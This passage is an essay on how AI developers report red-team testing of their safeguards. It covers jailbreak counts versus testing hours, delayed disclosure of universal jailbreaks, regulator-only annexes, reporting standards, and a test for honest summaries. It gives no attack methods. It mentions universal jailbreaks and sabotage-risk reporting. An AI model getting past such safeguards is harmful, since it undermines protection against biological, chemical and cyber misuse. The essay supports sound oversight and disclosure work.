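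Candor can also create legal risk. If someone misuses Model X, the victims' lawyers will quote the sentence about the unfixed variation to show that the company knew about it. Silence is legally risky too, since some laws now forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even so, a cautious lawyer may prefer a vague sentence to an exact one.

Judging safeguards by the number of jailbreaks found penalizes the developers who test most. Suppose two companies have equally good safeguards, and a skilled tester finds a serious jailbreak every 100 hours on average. The first company pays for 1,000 hours of testing and finds about ten jailbreaks. The second pays for 50 hours and has a 61% chance of finding none. A journalist who counts jailbreaks will conclude that the first company's model is far less safe.

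A count of jailbreaks is more informative if companies also report the hours spent testing, and especially if they report the highest jailbreak rate that their results can't rule out. A company that finds ten jailbreaks in 1,000 hours can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than one every 59 hours. A company that finds none in 50 hours can only rule out a rate higher than one every 17 hours. By this measure, the first company has better evidence of safety, provided that its testers were at least as skilled.

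Openness doesn't always bring punishment. The Next Web called Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors the most serious thing in the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the report had improved his view of the company somewhat, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it didn't have to. He still disputed many of the report's arguments and thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust should have asked for an outside review.

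### Ways to disclose more safely

Delaying publication of the details solves part of the problem. A developer could announce immediately that testers had found a universal jailbreak, then describe the general method after fixing the jailbreak or after a set deadline, whichever came first. Without a deadline, the developer could keep the method secret indefinitely by never fixing the jailbreak.

Developers could also publish, every three months, the hours of testing, the number of serious jailbreaks, the typical time to fix one, and how many still worked. These aggregate figures reveal little about any single attack. Developers should report them separately for biological, chemical and cyber misuse.

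The most sensitive material could go in an annex that only regulators read. At present, even urgent warnings can reach officials haphazardly. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how people passed on concerns about Fable's safeguards informally and officials then improvised a response. A regulator that already had the unredacted test results would have been better prepared to judge Amazon's warning.

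Developers can also use an annex to hide embarrassing results. Having someone outside the company read what it removed helps prevent this. When Anthropic published a trial report in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models, it showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For a similar report in February 2026, Anthropic said it removed text either because publishing it would increase the risk of misuse or because it was commercially sensitive and of too little benefit to the public. The second reason is easier to abuse. Developers could reasonably keep the method of an attack in the annex, but they should always publish that the attack succeeded.

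Common formats would make omissions easier to notice. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies before proposing *STREAM*, a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposed preliminary reporting tiers for biological safety tests. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, a standard for outside testers. To follow it, SecureBio asks for two versions of a model, one as close as possible to the product and one without safeguards, which shows what an attacker would gain by getting past them.

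These formats mostly concern what a model can do. The GovAI report comes closer to covering safeguards. It recommends that companies report their results on shared tests, how easily testers got past the safeguards, how capable the model remained afterwards, and how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked. It also recommends that they specify how their requirements will rise as models become more helpful to attackers. GovAI sketches overall "safeguard levels", which would be convenient for buyers. But a single level could hide the same weaknesses as a single average score, so companies should publish the separate results next to it.

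### A rule for honest reporting

A developer has reported partial protection honestly if people who read only the summary would trust the safeguards no less after seeing all the evidence. The summary therefore has to include the most serious successful attack and how much effort it took, any serious weakness that remains, who can still get past the safeguards, and how the risk compares with withholding the model. The full report should cover the rest of the checklist, and an outsider should have checked any evidence that isn't public.

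Passing doesn't mean that the developer was right to release the model, but an honest report makes it possible for others to dispute the developer's reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, from February 2026. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and had significant objections to the rigor of the argument and to how Anthropic had interpreted its results.

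Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 came fairly close to meeting this rule, because it mentioned AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak and admitted that completely preventing such jailbreaks was probably impossible. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 failed, because it opened with a firm promise and left AISI's universal jailbreaks to a much later chapter. OpenAI could have fixed the summary by moving a sentence already in the card to the front.
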